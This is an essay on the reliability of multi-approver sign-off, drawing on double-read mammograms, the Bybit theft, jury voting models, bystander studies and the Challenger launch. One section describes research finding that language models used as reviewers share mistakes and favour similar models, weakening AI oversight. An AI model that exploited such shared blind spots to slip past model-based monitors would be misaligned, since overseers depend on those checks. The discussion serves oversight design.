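Breast screening offers better evidence because it keeps the two judgments more separate. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray), and either can recall the woman for further tests. Sending her home is the equivalent of approval, and both readers must agree to it.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* examined 99,013 screenings in which the second radiologist did not see the first one's verdict. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reader therefore prevented 82 false approvals and caused 530 more wrongful refusals, or between six and seven for each cancer found. This is close to the exchange of 16 for 81 in the invented company, but much easier to accept because a missed cancer is far worse than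 a needless return visit. Of the second reader's extra recalls, 13% turned out to be cancer, against 21% of the first reader's, as one would expect after the first reader had picked out the easier cases. These figures leave out the cancers that both radiologists missed, which would show how correlated their mistakes were.

Some units send disputed readings to a third radiologist or a group, a step called arbitration. If the company in the example let a third, independent reviewer settle every split, it would approve about 10 unsafe proposals and block about 25 safe ones, and the third reviewer would review only 194 of the 1,000 proposals. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues audited a weekly meeting at a hospital in Bath that discussed the women whom at least one reader wanted to recall (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*). Of 395 women,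 the meeting sent 183 home and recalled 212, and 51 of those recalled had cancer.

Arbitration reduces needless recalls, but it cannot correct a shared miss. A mammogram that both readers pass never reaches the meeting.

A low rate of disagreement between mammogram readers is not evidence that they are independent, or even that they are good. At a unit in Dundee, Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024) found that an experienced team disagreed on 0.7% of mammograms and a less experienced one on 2.5%. The experienced readers were probably right more often, but two readers who make the same mistakes would also rarely disagree.

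### Several signers and one false display

Separate people can still depend on one source of information. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required several employees to sign before it moved money out of its offline store. On 21 February 2025 its signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, and thieves took about $1.46 billion. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the signers viewed transactions on a web page supplied by an outside company, which the attackers had altered to show a legitimate transfer while the signers were authorising something else.

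Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* reports that, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, every signer saw the same false display, which showed the correct address. Each signer may have checked the screen carefully. For this transaction r was effectively 1, and ten more signers looking at the same page would probably have approved it too.

The signers could also have checked the details on a separate hardware device, but they approved without doing so. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* lists other measures that might have stopped the theft, including a simulation that shows where the money will go before anyone signs, a check of the raw transaction data, and a delay on large withdrawals. The first two would give the signers another source of evidence, and the delay would give them time to use it.

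### An AI model as the second reviewer

A language model can act as a cheap second reviewer, and a model from a different company may look like an independent one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that software engineers are also experimenting again with N-version programming, which uses many versions of a program, now that models can write them cheaply.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar the mistakes of more than 350 models are. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but so did more accurate models,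 even after the researchers controlled for company and design. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The researchers also had models grade each other's answers without an answer key. Each grader underrated models more accurate than itself. It overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that model judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. People find it harder to spot the mistakes of capable models, so they may rely more on AI reviewers just as those reviewers become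 less independent.

Forecasting gives a direct estimate of r, though for older models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which are made by three different companies, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that puts the typical figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from separate research, and because an event that surprises everyone makes any group of forecasters wrong in the same direction. If two AI reviewers' errors were this correlated when judging unsafe proposals, both would approve about 16 of the 100 in the example.

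Polling more models may not fix shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Letting any one model block an answer by objecting would catch many errors that a majority vote misses. But it would also block many correct answers, and nobody would know in advance which objector to believe.

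Capable models can be good reviewers even when their mistakes are highly correlated. Two reviewers who each approve only 5% of unsafe proposals, with a correlation of 0.8, together pass about 4 in every 100. Two independent reviewers who each approve 20% also pass 4. In the first case, however, one reviewer alone would have passed only 5, so the second adds little protection. These studies used exam questions and forecasts, and a safety review may produce a different pattern of mistakes.

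Pairing a person with software may work better than pairing two similar models. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* includes a study from 2006–2007 in which 28,204 women had their mammograms read both by two people and by one person with software that marked suspicious areas. Two people found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women, and one person with software found 7.02 but recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). That software was far simpler than current AI, and the readers all had at least six years' experience.

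### Making judgments less alike

Giving reviewers separate evidence helps most when the shared information might be false. If both keyholders read a safety report from the team that built the product, a mistake in the report can mislead both of them, however different their backgrounds. One of them could instead commission a second set of tests or examine the raw results. This takes more work than sending the report to another person, so it makes most sense for the few facts on which the decision depends.

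Having each reviewer make a first judgment without seeing the other's removes another source of correlation and takes little effort. The Sydney hospital required this in a written policy, but nurses almost never followed it. Building the rule into the process is more reliable, for example with a form that hides the first reviewer's verdict until the second has entered one. The reviewers can then discuss any disagreement, which the written first judgments preserve.

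Different methods and training can also help, but only if the difference affects what people miss. The common faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers deliberately look for ways components could fail together and change the design to avoid them. A company could similarly ask what its first reviewer tends to overlook and choose a second who is good at that, even if the second is a worse reviewer overall. In the running example, if the second reviewer approves 30% of unsafe proposals but errs independently of the first, the pair lets 6 through. A second reviewer as good as the first, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, would leave 12. If the independent reviewer judges safe proposals as well as the first does, the independent pair also blocks about 40 more safe proposals than the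 correlated pair. Diversity has other drawbacks too. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because dissimilar equipment is more complex and leads to maintenance errors.

None of these measures deals with keyholders who agree because they fear the same boss, since such people may see the danger perfectly well.

To learn how correlated its reviewers are, a company needs cases in which the truth eventually came out and a record of what each reviewer thought beforehand. Counting their disagreements is not enough. For rare disasters, there may never be enough such cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence between programs when failures must be extremely rare, and that informal arguments are too weak to justify assuming it. A company that expects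 to consider one dangerous release in a decade faces the same difficulty. It can plant flawed proposals among the real ones and see which reviewers catch them, as the researchers did with the nurses, but it can only plant flaws of a kind somebody has already thought of.

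## Why a voter may approve against their own judgment when all must agree

Keyholders can judge a proposal independently and still vote against their own judgment. Suppose three people must all approve a new product, and one of them concludes from her own tests that it is probably unsafe. If either colleague refuses, the company will not release the product however she votes. Her vote matters only if both approve, which would mean that two competent people have examined the product and found it acceptable. She may reasonably conclude that her tests misled her, and approve.

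A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, given how the others vote. Under proceed-by-all, a keyholder's vote is pivotal only when everyone else has approved, and their approval is itself evidence for approving. She can suppose that they all approved without knowing how they voted, because otherwise her vote has no effect. Bostrom and colleagues' advice to people who can each act alone rests on similar reasoning, although there it makes people more cautious.

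Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) models this reasoning in a jury that must be unanimous to convict. In the model, wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals can both be common, although people usually expect unanimity to protect the innocent while letting some of the guilty go. A larger jury may even be more likely than a smaller one to convict an innocent person. The model applies to sign-off if conviction stands for approval, a guilty defendant for a safe proposal, and an innocent defendant for an unsafe one. Guilt corresponds to safety because wrongful conviction and false approval are the errors that people adopt unanimity to prevent.

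### Three keyholders who are each right 70% of the time

Suppose half of all proposals are safe. Each keyholder privately receives a favourable or unfavourable signal. Each signal is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The keyholders vote without talking to each other. They all want to approve a proposal if the chance that it is safe exceeds the same threshold. A threshold of one half means that they consider approving an unsafe proposal and refusing a safe one equally bad.

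A keyholder deciding alone after an unfavourable signal would put the chance of safety at 30% and refuse. Suppose instead that there are three keyholders and the other two vote sincerely, that is, according to their own signals, as Condorcet's theorem assumes. Her vote changes the outcome only if both of the others approve, which means both received favourable signals. One of those signals cancels hers, and the other leaves odds of 7 to 3 that the proposal is safe, so she should approve. Sincere voting by all three is therefore not an equilibrium, because a keyholder with an unfavourable signal could do better by changing only her own vote.

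Everyone always approving is not an equilibrium either. The others' approvals would then reveal nothing about their signals, so a keyholder with an unfavourable signal would be back at 30% and should refuse. In equilibrium, keyholders with favourable signals always approve, and those with unfavourable signals approve with a probability m just high enough that the others' approvals leave them indifferent between approving and refusing.

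To find m, let a be the accuracy of a signal and n the number of keyholders. Each keyholder approves a safe proposal with probability a + (1 − a)m and an unsafe one with probability (1 − a) + am. A keyholder with an unfavourable signal is undecided if her signal and the other n − 1 approvals are together as likely to come from a safe proposal as from an unsafe one:

(1 − a)[a + (1 − a)m]ⁿ⁻¹ = a[(1 − a) + am]ⁿ⁻¹.

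Write R for the (n − 1)th root of a/(1 − a). The solution is

m = [a − R(1 − a)] / [Ra − (1 − a)].

With three keyholders who are each right 70% of the time, R is about 1.53 and m about 0.31. Each keyholder approves an unsafe proposal with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.31, or about 0.52, and all three approve it about 14% of the time. If they voted sincerely, all three would approve it with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%.

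| Keyholders, all of whom must approve | Approve despite an unfavourable signal | Unsafe approved | Unsafe approved if all vote sincerely | Safe blocked | Safe blocked if all vote sincerely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0% | 9% | 9% | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 2.7% | 50% | 66% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 0.07% | 48% | 88% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | under 0.001% | 48% | 99% |

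In this model, adding keys can raise the rate of false approvals. A third key raises it from 9% to 14%. With twelve keys it is 21%, and it approaches about 23% as the group grows. Even then the group passes fewer unsafe proposals than one keyholder deciding alone, but it does worse than a majority vote. Under a unanimity rule, eleven keyholders would pass about 21% of unsafe proposals and block 48% of safe ones. Under majority rule, they could vote sincerely and would make each error only about 8% of the time.

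The problem does not arise with two keyholders in this example. If one signal is favourable and the other unfavourable, the proposal is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the keyholder with the unfavourable signal loses nothing by refusing. But this result is borderline. If 60% of all proposals were safe, a keyholder with an unfavourable signal would do better to approve whenever her colleague had approved sincerely.

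### When an extra key tempts people to approve

More cautious keyholders can vote sincerely in somewhat larger groups. If the keyholders in the example thought a false approval ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, up to four of them could vote sincerely. With a fifth, a keyholder with an unfavourable signal would have to weigh it against four favourable ones. The odds of safety would then be nearly 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 needed to justify approval.

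At the company with 1,000 proposals, each reviewer approves 20% of the 100 unsafe proposals and 90% of the 900 safe ones. With two reviewers, there are 81 safe and 16 unsafe proposals that the first has approved and the second is about to refuse, so refusing is right if a false approval is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With three reviewers, there are about 73 safe and 3 unsafe proposals that the first two have approved and the third is about to refuse, and the ratio is about 23. If reviewers vote sincerely, a second or third key is worth having only above these same ratios. Below them, the extra key would block too many safe proposals to be worthwhile, and a reviewer is tempted to approve against their own judgment.

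If the company thinks a false approval is ten times as bad as a false rejection, its two reviewers will vote sincerely and pass 4 unsafe proposals. Three reviewers would pass about 3 unsafe proposals because they would sometimes override their doubts. If they voted sincerely, they would pass fewer than 1. Four reviewers would pass about 4, and with very many reviewers the number approaches 8.

Strategic voting of this kind lets well-intentioned people soften a rule that is too strict for their purposes. In the company, three reviewers who sometimes override their doubts do slightly less total harm than three who never do, because they block about 30 fewer safe proposals. But two reviewers do less harm than either group of three. An organisation that adds reviewers to avoid ever approving anything unsafe may lose speed without getting the protection it wanted.

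### Letting the keyholders talk

Jurors talk before they vote, and so do most executives. If the three keyholders with 70% signals honestly shared what they knew, they would have the same evidence as well as the same aims, so none of them would have a reason to vote against the group's conclusion. They would approve whenever at least two signals were favourable. Compared with voting without talking, this would cut wrongful refusals from 50% to about 22% and raise false approvals from 14% to about 22%. They would accept this because they consider the two errors equally bad. More cautious keyholders with the same evidence would require three favourable signals.

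Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) argued that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had left out two features of real trials. Jurors can communicate, and the judge may declare a mistrial if they can't agree. Coughlan identified general conditions under which either feature makes sincere voting an equilibrium. He found that when jurors vote sincerely for these reasons, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

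The possibility of a mistrial changes what a juror can infer when her vote affects the outcome. If acquittal also needs unanimity, her vote matters both when all the others vote to convict and when all the others vote to acquit. These cases are evidence for opposite verdicts, so she has less reason to distrust her own judgment. Company sign-off lacks this symmetry, because a single refusal is enough to keep a product off the market. But a proposer who can revise and resubmit a refused proposal has something like a retrial, which makes a mistaken refusal less harmful.

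Both of Coughlan's remedies have limits. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, point out that jurors may have to vote on the same case repeatedly before they agree, and that communication reveals everything only if jurors have very similar preferences. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen found in 2006 that when members are unsure of one another's preferences, honest discussion is especially hard to sustain if each member has a veto.

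Suppose an executive who wants to launch a product knows of one worrying test and suspects that a colleague would refuse over it. If everyone must agree to proceed, mentioning the test may stop the launch, so she has a reason to keep quiet. Under majority rule, the colleague's refusal might not matter, so she risks less by being open. The veto lets the cautious colleague stop the product, but it also gives others a motive to hide the evidence he needs to decide when to use it.

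Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved in 2007 that if members can communicate freely before voting, a wide range of voting rules, not including unanimity, can produce the same set of outcomes. Under a majority rule, once everybody votes for what the discussion recommended, no member can change the result by switching, so nobody has a reason to switch. Under unanimity, one member can still block approval, so the group has to satisfy its most reluctant member as well as share its evidence.

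Good discussion takes time as well as honesty, and requiring unanimity may help provide the time. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee whose members decide at each date whether to vote for an alternative or gather more information. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. A keyholder who wants another week of tests can insist on it if everyone must agree to stop, but under majority rule members in a hurry can outvote her. The extra time is a better argument for vetoes than the hope that people will talk more openly under them. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

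### What people do in the laboratory

The model assumes that voters can do some difficult reasoning, in which they imagine that everyone else has approved and work out what that implies. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people vote as though they reason this way. Groups of three or six made a jury-like decision, with each participant holding some private information. Some groups decided by majority and others needed unanimity to "convict", and some could discuss the case before voting.

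In groups that had to be unanimous, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed towards innocence. Individual votes fitted Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions fairly well, but groups that needed unanimity made fewer wrongful convictions than groups that decided by majority, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

Small differences in individual votes multiply under unanimity, so individual votes can be close to the theory's predictions while group decisions are not. In the table above, six keyholders approve despite an unfavourable signal 65% of the time and together pass 19% of unsafe proposals. If they did so half the time, they would pass only 7.5%, so a moderate reluctance to vote against one's own evidence is enough to restore most of the protection. The experiment therefore supports the claim that unanimity tempts people to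 approve against their own judgment, but not the claim that this temptation makes unanimity worse at preventing false approvals.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with common interests and groups with conflicting ones. Without discussion, the rules produced significantly different outcomes, as theory predicted. When participants could talk first, the differences shrank significantly and the groups did better under every rule. Participants sent their messages to the whole group and usually revealed what they privately knew, more often than theories in which people hide inconvenient evidence would predict.

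The finding fits Blinder and Morgan's experiment, in which students talked freely and did equally well under majority and unanimity. But participants in such experiments play for small sums and don't have to work together afterwards. An executive who mentions a worrying test result may delay the project of a colleague she will see every day for years, so she has more reason to keep quiet than the participants did.

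### Dissent that does not block

Under unanimity, a refusal both signals unfavourable evidence and stops the proposal. A keyholder with mild doubts may want to express them without stopping the proposal, but she can only block it or vote as though she had no doubts. Bouton and colleagues propose separating these two effects by letting each member consent, dissent or veto. A proposal passes if enough members consent and nobody vetoes. When the required number is a majority, this is majority rule with veto power.

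Their main example has three members whose signals are right two-thirds of the time. The two possible truths are equally likely, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. Under unanimity the members face the same difficulty as before, and by the calculation above the group reaches the truth 65% of the time. Under majority rule with a veto, members with favourable signals consent, those with unfavourable signals dissent, and nobody has an informational reason to veto. The group then reaches the truth 74% of the time, the best possible with three such signals. Bouton and colleagues write that the group makes the right decision about 88% of the time under unanimity and always under majority rule with a veto. Their 88% appears to be the ratio of 65 to 74, since even a group that uses all its evidence perfectly is sometimes wrong.

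The new rule still lets members veto proposals that would harm their own interests. In the model, some members may prefer the status quo whatever the evidence shows, and they will veto under either rule. The other members can vote as if no such person exists, because if one does, the proposal fails however they vote. Members who care about the truth gain from the new rule.

A member should also veto if her evidence is strong enough to outweigh favourable signals from all the other members. With three members and signals that are 70% accurate, her unfavourable signal would have to be at least 5.4 times as likely for an unsafe proposal as for a safe one, whereas an ordinary unfavourable signal is only 2.3 times as likely. An engineer who has seen a car's brakes fail in testing might have evidence this strong.

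In the company with 1,000 proposals, suppose a false approval is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If a proposal passed when at least two of three reviewers consented and none vetoed it, the company would do as well as with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements, and any reviewer could still stop a proposal. Counting each wrongful refusal as 1, the total harm would be 129, against 211 under the two-key rule, which requires both of two reviewers to approve. But 10 false approvals would get through instead of 4, so a company that thought them 30 times as bad as wrongful refusals would do better with the two-key rule.

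The rule has two weaknesses that matter for a company. The less serious one is that it has another equilibrium, in which members ignore the option to dissent and vote as they would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues think this is less likely, and the group would do no worse than under unanimity. The more serious one is that the model includes members who oppose every change for private reasons but none who favour change for private reasons. If two of three keyholders stand to gain from a launch, they can form the majority themselves. A colleague with moderate doubts must then either let the proposal pass or use a veto that the designers meant her to keep for stronger evidence.

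The United Nations Security Council already works roughly this way. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, and a permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain without blocking it. Bouton and colleagues suggest that NATO and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, consider similar rules. They also point out that asking "does anyone object?" and counting silence as consent doesn't solve the problem. A member still has only two choices, so the strategic problem is the same as when everybody must vote yes.

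### How closely real sign-off resembles the model

The model fits best when many keyholders vote at the same time, share the same aims, hold separate evidence and cannot discuss it. Few companies work like this. Sign-off often involves two or three people, and with so few, the problem is small or absent if they fear false approvals much more than wrongful refusals. Keyholders can also usually ask one another what they know. One who is tempted to sign because her colleagues have signed can ask for their reasons, which are far better evidence than their approval alone.

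Keyholders from different organisations, such as a company and a regulator, may be unable to talk freely because each organisation holds information it cannot legally or safely share. An outside keyholder may then have to infer a good deal from the company's approval, so a form that lets her record a doubt without refusing would be useful. When keyholders inside one company write down separate first judgments before they talk, their judgments are more independent, and a colleague who is keen to approve finds it harder to leave out an awkward result.

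Career stakes weaken the argument for approving against one's own judgment, although they probably make people do it more often. Pivotal reasoning works only if the other approvals are evidence of safety. Suppose that in the three-person example each colleague approves half of all proposals automatically, out of ambition or fear, and judges the rest on the evidence. If a keyholder's own signal is unfavourable, her colleagues' two approvals would then raise the chance of safety from 30% to only about 42%, and she should refuse. She should also be wary if both colleagues relied on the same report, because their two approvals would count as one and raise the chance only to 50%.

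A keyholder may also approve because she would lose a promotion if she refused, whether or not her vote was pivotal. The experiments cannot show how often people in companies approve for this reason, or because they feel less responsible when others also sign. To an outsider, both kinds of approval look the same as one based on careful inference from colleagues' votes.

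## Shared responsibility and the care each approver takes

Suppose two managers approve a heater that later catches fire. The head of engineering read only the summary because she knew the head of safety would study the whole file. He did, and had doubts, but he approved the heater anyway because, with two names on the form, the decision did not feel like his. When the owners of the burnt houses ask who is to blame, each manager blames the other.

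The head of engineering made less effort because someone else would check. The head of safety felt less accountable because someone else shared the decision, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The owners find it hard to hold any one person responsible because many people contributed to the decision in different ways. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Each of these problems can occur without the others, though people often confuse them. A reviewer can skim a file and still feel fully answerable for it, and outsiders may be unable to tell who was responsible for a decision even though everyone involved knows exactly what they did.

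### How much slack cancels the second key

At the company with 1,000 proposals, two independent reviewers who each approve about 45% of the unsafe ones will both approve about 20% of them (0.45 × 0.45), the same share as one careful reviewer. If both reviewers become equally less careful, each must therefore become more than twice as likely to approve an unsafe proposal before the second approval stops adding protection. If only one becomes less careful, the pair never does worse than the careful reviewer alone, even if the less careful one approves everything.

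If the two approvers tend to make the same mistakes, a smaller drop in each one's care is enough to make the pair no better than one careful reviewer. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the pair matches that reviewer when each approves 31% of unsafe proposals. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 24%.

Reviewers may slack by signing some files unread. If they do so independently and judge the rest as carefully as before, the pair approves as many unsafe proposals as one careful reviewer when each signs 31% of files unread. If they skip the same files, perhaps those that arrive just before a holiday, the figure is 17%. At the independent rate of 31%, the pair also blocks 120 safe proposals, against 90 for one careful reviewer. A company that thinks a false approval is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal would therefore do better with one careful reviewer once each of the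 pair independently signs more than about a quarter of files unread.

### Do people do less when others share the task?

Psychologists have measured slackening of this kind in simpler tasks. In 1979 Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students in blindfolds and headphones to shout as loudly as they could. The students made 82% as much noise as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% when they believed five others were. A safety reviewer has far more at stake, so these figures are a poor guide to how much she would slacken.

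Emergencies resemble joint approvals in that one person acting is enough, just as one refusal is enough to block a decision that needs everyone's agreement. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with what seemed to be other students, one of whom appeared to have a seizure. Of those who thought they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

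The other listeners were recordings. If the members of a real group had behaved this way independently, at least one of two people would have gone for help 86% of the time, and at least one of five 84% of the time. Each person's chance of acting fell by almost exactly enough to cancel the benefit of having more people.

Peter Fischer and colleagues combined more than 100 comparisons in a 2011 meta-analysis and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise more quickly. In a 2020 study, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present.

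A flaw in a safety file is much less obvious than a street fight. People who are unsure whether something is wrong look at how others react, and may conclude that all is well because nobody else seems worried. An unsure keyholder may likewise be reassured by three signatures already on the form, even if the earlier signers had doubts too.

### Why more guards may not mean more security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Each guard might rely on the others ("social shirking"), any added guard might be working for the attackers, and managers who feel better protected might take more risks.

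In an example of the second danger, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, officials had failed to remove guards after a political crackdown gave those guards a motive.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone and loses 15 percentage points for each colleague added. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. He compared it with models in which each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, and guards succeed or fail independently, n guards who are each effective with probability e have a 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ chance of stopping it.

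| Guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each added guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each added guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three models, but the models give different results for a third, and nobody has published data that would show which is right. Bunn thinks it implausible that a handful of colleagues would reduce a guard's effectiveness to nothing, since so many sites employ large forces. He adds that having more guards can also raise morale. Guards at some American power plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned.

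Simulations can show only what follows from their assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, modelled managers who keep hiring guards until they feel safe. In the model, infiltrators reduced security when managers hired guards faster than they could supervise them. Shirking wasted some of the new guards' effort and made the infiltration problem worse.

Bunn suggests learning more from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site. But guards know when an exercise is taking place and are unlikely to shirk during one. An approver who knows that someone is studying how carefully she reads is also unlikely to shirk.

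### When nobody feels that the decision is theirs

People may also act worse in a group without being any less attentive. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, gave 252 people in Bonn a choice between taking €10 and saving a healthy mouse that would otherwise die. Among people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice would die if even one member took the money. In these groups 58.6% took it, and no group saved its mice. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

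The difference is barely statistically significant, but it reappeared when Falk and colleagues replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When the groups played again, their share rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people who decided alone hardly changed. Participants were more likely to take the money if they thought it unlikely that all seven others would refuse it.

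In these experiments, one yes was enough to do the harm, the reverse of proceed-by-all, so a member could tell himself that refusing was useless. A keyholder doesn't have that excuse, because her refusal always stops the proposal. If all eight members had needed to agree, and 58.6% of people had still been willing, only about 1% of groups would have killed their mice.

A keyholder can still reason that her approval does no harm unless everyone else approves too. Suppose approving earns her boss's goodwill whether or not the product is launched. Let b be the chance that the other keyholders approve, and c the harm of a launch, measured in units of her benefit. Approving gains her 1 and causes an expected harm of bc, so if she weighs only these, she approves whenever c is below 1/b. Falk and colleagues derive the same condition for their participants. With one colleague who approves a fifth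 of unsafe proposals, she would accept a harm up to five times her benefit, compared with a harm no larger than her benefit if she decided alone. If the reward comes only when the product is launched, b multiplies both the benefit and the harm and cancels out, so the colleague gives her no extra reason to approve.

Firing squads spread responsibility on purpose. Several people shoot at once, and the organisers often load one gun, chosen at random, with a blank. No shooter can be sure that he killed anybody, which makes it easier to take part. This suits an organisation that has already made a decision and wants reluctant people to carry it out. But approvers are supposed to make the decision, and organisations often ask them because they may be reluctant.

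### Who gets the blame

In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014), participants voted one after another on an outcome that could hurt others, who could then punish individual voters. The victims punished the pivotal voter, whose vote decided the outcome, significantly more than the rest. Some voters left the deciding vote to later voters to avoid being pivotal. The punishment finding may be fragile, because in a later thesis, *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, pivotal voters did not receive significantly more punishment, and victims responded to how unkind a vote was.

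Under majority rule, a five-to-nothing vote has no pivotal voter, so every member can truthfully say that the proposal would have passed without his vote. Under proceed-by-all, each approver is pivotal because any one of them could have stopped the proposal. Adding keyholders therefore does not divide the responsibility for a false approval, even if it feels divided. Thompson similarly argues that each official should be judged personally, by what he caused and whether he acted knowingly and freely. He thinks that blaming only the person at the top, or the whole organisation, distorts the meaning of responsibility.

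The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome that several people's actions produced, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for the heater is fragmented, since one manager is answerable for not reading the file and the other for keeping quiet about his doubts. A void could arise if a chemist correctly approved a material, an electrician correctly approved a circuit, and nobody had the job of asking whether the two were safe together.

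### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had let hot gas escape. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by William Rogers, traced the approvals through four levels: the contractor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters; NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center; the shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center; and NASA headquarters.

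On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned Marshall by telephone that cold would stiffen the rings. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight. Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, but one of them, George Hardy, said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol had a veto in practice.

Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer. During the break, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, and the engineers who objected had no vote. Joe Kilminster, another vice president, signed a faxed recommendation that gave technical reasons for launching and did not mention that engineers still disagreed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at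 the launch site, had refused to sign.

Marshall's managers treated the matter as settled at their level and did not tell Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme at Johnson, or Jesse Moore, the headquarters official who made the final decision, about it. The commission concluded that the launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

Each of the upper levels at NASA could have stopped the launch, but on the seals they had nothing to judge except the approval from below. In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, each level examines the project afresh, whereas NASA's upper levels repeated the lower levels' mistake. The extra approvals added almost no protection against a seal failure, however conscientious the approvers were.

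The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in a 1996 book that Marshall's managers followed the rules for reporting problems rather than evading responsibility, and that over several years they and the engineers had come to accept damage to the seals as normal. If she is right, urging the managers to feel more responsible would have changed little, but a rule requiring disagreements to be reported to higher management might have helped.

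### Which remedies work

Among ways to keep people careful when they share responsibility, making each person's contribution visible has the best experimental support. In 1981 Williams, Harkins and Latané told students that the equipment could measure each person's noise within a group, and the students then shouted about as loudly together as alone. A named signature shows only that someone approved, so a company that wants visible effort should also ask what the signer examined and why she was satisfied. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability research found that people think more self-critically if they know beforehand that they must justify how they reached a decision to someone whose opinion they don't know. When they know that person's opinion, they tend to adopt it. Written reasons are therefore less useful if the only reader is a chief executive who has already announced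 a launch date.

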